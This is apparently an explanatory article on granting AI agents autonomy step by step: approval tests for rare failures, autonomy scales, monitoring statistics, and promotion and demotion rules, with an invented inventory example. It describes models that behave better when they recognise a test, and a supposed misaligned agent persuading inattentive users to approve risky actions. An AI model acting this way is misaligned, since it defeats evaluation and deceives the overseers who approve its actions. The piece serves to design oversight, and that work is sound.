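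Some failures are too rare for any practical approval test to rule out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of its research and engineering agents' decisions in August 2026. To show that an agent would trigger blocks less often than that, developers would need about 141,000 independent trials without a single block. Yet the agents made over a billion decisions that month, so the system blocked more than 21,000. Not every blocked action would have caused harm, and the system may have missed some harmful ones. For failures this rare, developers have to limit the damage an agent can do and keep monitoring it after approval.

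### When a student recognizes the test

These calculations assume that the student behaves in a test as it would at work. But OpenAI found that, as training continued, some of its models increasingly reasoned about how they were being graded. A student that recognizes a test might follow rules it would otherwise ignore. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since made-up company names or unusually tidy files may prompt different behaviour.

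Suppose a student makes a harmful choice in 5% of real tasks but never in a task it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.5%, which gives it a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If it recognizes every test, it will pass no matter how many more of the same tests are added.

A developer can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work and keeping the usual tools and message formats. The developer can also tell the student that some tasks are tests and others are real, then compare its behaviour on the two. A large difference is a good reason to withhold approval, but finding none is weaker evidence for granting it, because the student may not believe what it has been told.

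The most direct check is to have the student work on live cases without letting its decisions take effect. A student that does well on this check might still misbehave once it has more freedom. Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. The student therefore still needs monitoring after supervision is reduced, even if it behaved well before.

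### Two ways to measure autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work, and adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy for AI agents. Each of the five levels describes the user's role, and the developer can choose a level independently of the agent's ability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action.

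Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a different scale, which describes how much of a task AI performs. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Anthropic labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | AI's part in the task (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | None |
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Marginal, with occasional convenience |
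| 2 | Collaborator, who shares planning and work with the agent | Assists, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives advice while the agent leads | Collaborates, doing large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Approver, who steps in when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Leads, doing most of the task while a person supervises and approves the output |
| 5 | Observer, who can only watch or switch the agent off | Autonomous, with little or no human involvement |

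The levels don't line up exactly. Collaboration is level 2 on one scale and level 3 on the other, for instance.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by measuring how much help it needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the required score, a user starts approving or rejecting its actions, then also gives advice, and keeps adding help until the agent reaches the score. An inventory agent that reaches the required 95% only when it can ask for advice would be at level 3. This method measures the help an agent needs to reach the required score, so it doesn't show whether the remaining failures are dangerous.

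Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index for tracking how much AI contributes to building its successors. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude evaluators rated how automated they were. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the automation scale "quite subjective". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI rate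 AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Even an accurate figure would show only how much of the work Claude does, not the quality of that work or whether less supervision would be safe.

Staff surveys aren't an easy replacement. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, in which the nonprofit evaluator METR examines an Anthropic risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams, but the public may still see little of what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions.

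### Rules for promotion and demotion

Most of the detailed rules for moving an agent between levels are still proposals. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes granting autonomy separately for each skill. The agent first observes, then writes practice drafts, then produces work that takes effect only after a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

Let $\rho(W_t)$ be the share of the agent's outputs in evaluation period $t$ that a person had to correct. After the first step, which needs only a person's permission, the agent moves up when

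$$\rho(W_t)<\rho(W_{t-3}),\qquad \rho(W_t)\le\tau,\qquad H=1$$

Here $\tau$ is the highest acceptable correction rate, and $H$ is 1 if a person has recorded an authorization. If the developer has a validated quality score for the outputs, their score must also be high enough. If the limit is 5% and the correction rates in successive periods are 12%, 9%, 6% and 4%, the agent qualifies as soon as somebody authorizes the promotion. Demotion happens automatically, without authorization, if the correction rate gets too high or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar.

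Under the first condition, an agent that never needs correcting can't qualify, because it can't improve on its earlier rate. A fixed limit on the correction rate, supported by enough trials, would avoid this. A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasional checks with planted cases. Their small pilot, which relied on an AI judge, tested changes in answer quality but not the promotion rule.

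Other proposals also make it easier to lose autonomy than to gain it. In *Soei* (2026), a coding agent earns each level of autonomy for a particular class of tasks and loses it if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. To merge and deploy code unattended, it needs signed records of where its work came from and a log that people can replay. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that repair computer networks. An agent that fails too often on one type of incident is demoted for that type alone, and repeated human overrides trigger a review. At the highest level, an agent can refine its own procedures, which would make its earlier test results out of date.

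Somebody also has to accept responsibility for what the agent does on its own. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organization is willing to assume. It predicts that most applications will stay within the lowest three of its five levels. At the third level, people supervise the agent and can interrupt or reverse its actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves its highest level for agents that may delegate limited authority to others. Delegation needs particular care because an approved agent could hand work to an untested one.

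According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, about 30,000 agents work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checks every action before it takes effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. The figures do not include how many harmful actions the monitoring misses.

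### From practice tasks to limited live work

Here is an invented plan for a student model learning to manage inventory. A wrong order is one for the wrong item or quantity. An unfinished job is less serious than a wrong order if the student reports it.

| Stage | What the student may do | Threshold for moving up | Ground for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Restock simulated inventories | No wrong orders in 299 varied inventories, and at most 10% unfinished | Any wrong order sends it back for teaching and a new test |
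| Shadow work | Draft orders from live stock records, which nobody sends | No wrong orders in 299 varied drafts | Any wrong order returns it to practice |
| Approved work | Send orders after the stock manager approves them | At most one correction in 473 varied orders | Three corrections within 100 orders return it to shadow work |
| Limited live work | Send up to 100 orders a day without approval, each worth at most $200 | Manager's renewal every three months | Five wrong orders in a day, or any attempt to bypass a limit |

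Liu and Wu's taught student, which failed 13.5% of its inventory attempts, would probably not get past practice. Shadow work uses live records, so the student is less likely to recognize that it is being tested. During approved work, the company plants one wrong order in about every 50. If the manager approves it, the company cancels the order and restarts the count towards 473, because the manager's earlier approvals may have been careless too.

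The last withdrawal rule allows for occasional chance mistakes. A student with a 1% error rate will make five or more mistakes in a day's 100 orders about once in 290 days. If its error rate rises to 5%, it will do so on 56% of days. A limit of three would detect the change sooner, but would also suspend a student with a 1% error rate about one day in 13. The $200 cap limits the cost of waiting for more evidence.

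The stock manager signs each promotion and keeps a record of the agent's version, test results and failures. If the company changes the model, harness, skills or tools, the agent loses its permission and returns to practice. For a small change, such as a clearer sentence in a skill, the manager may approve a shorter series of tests, but must sign for that decision too.
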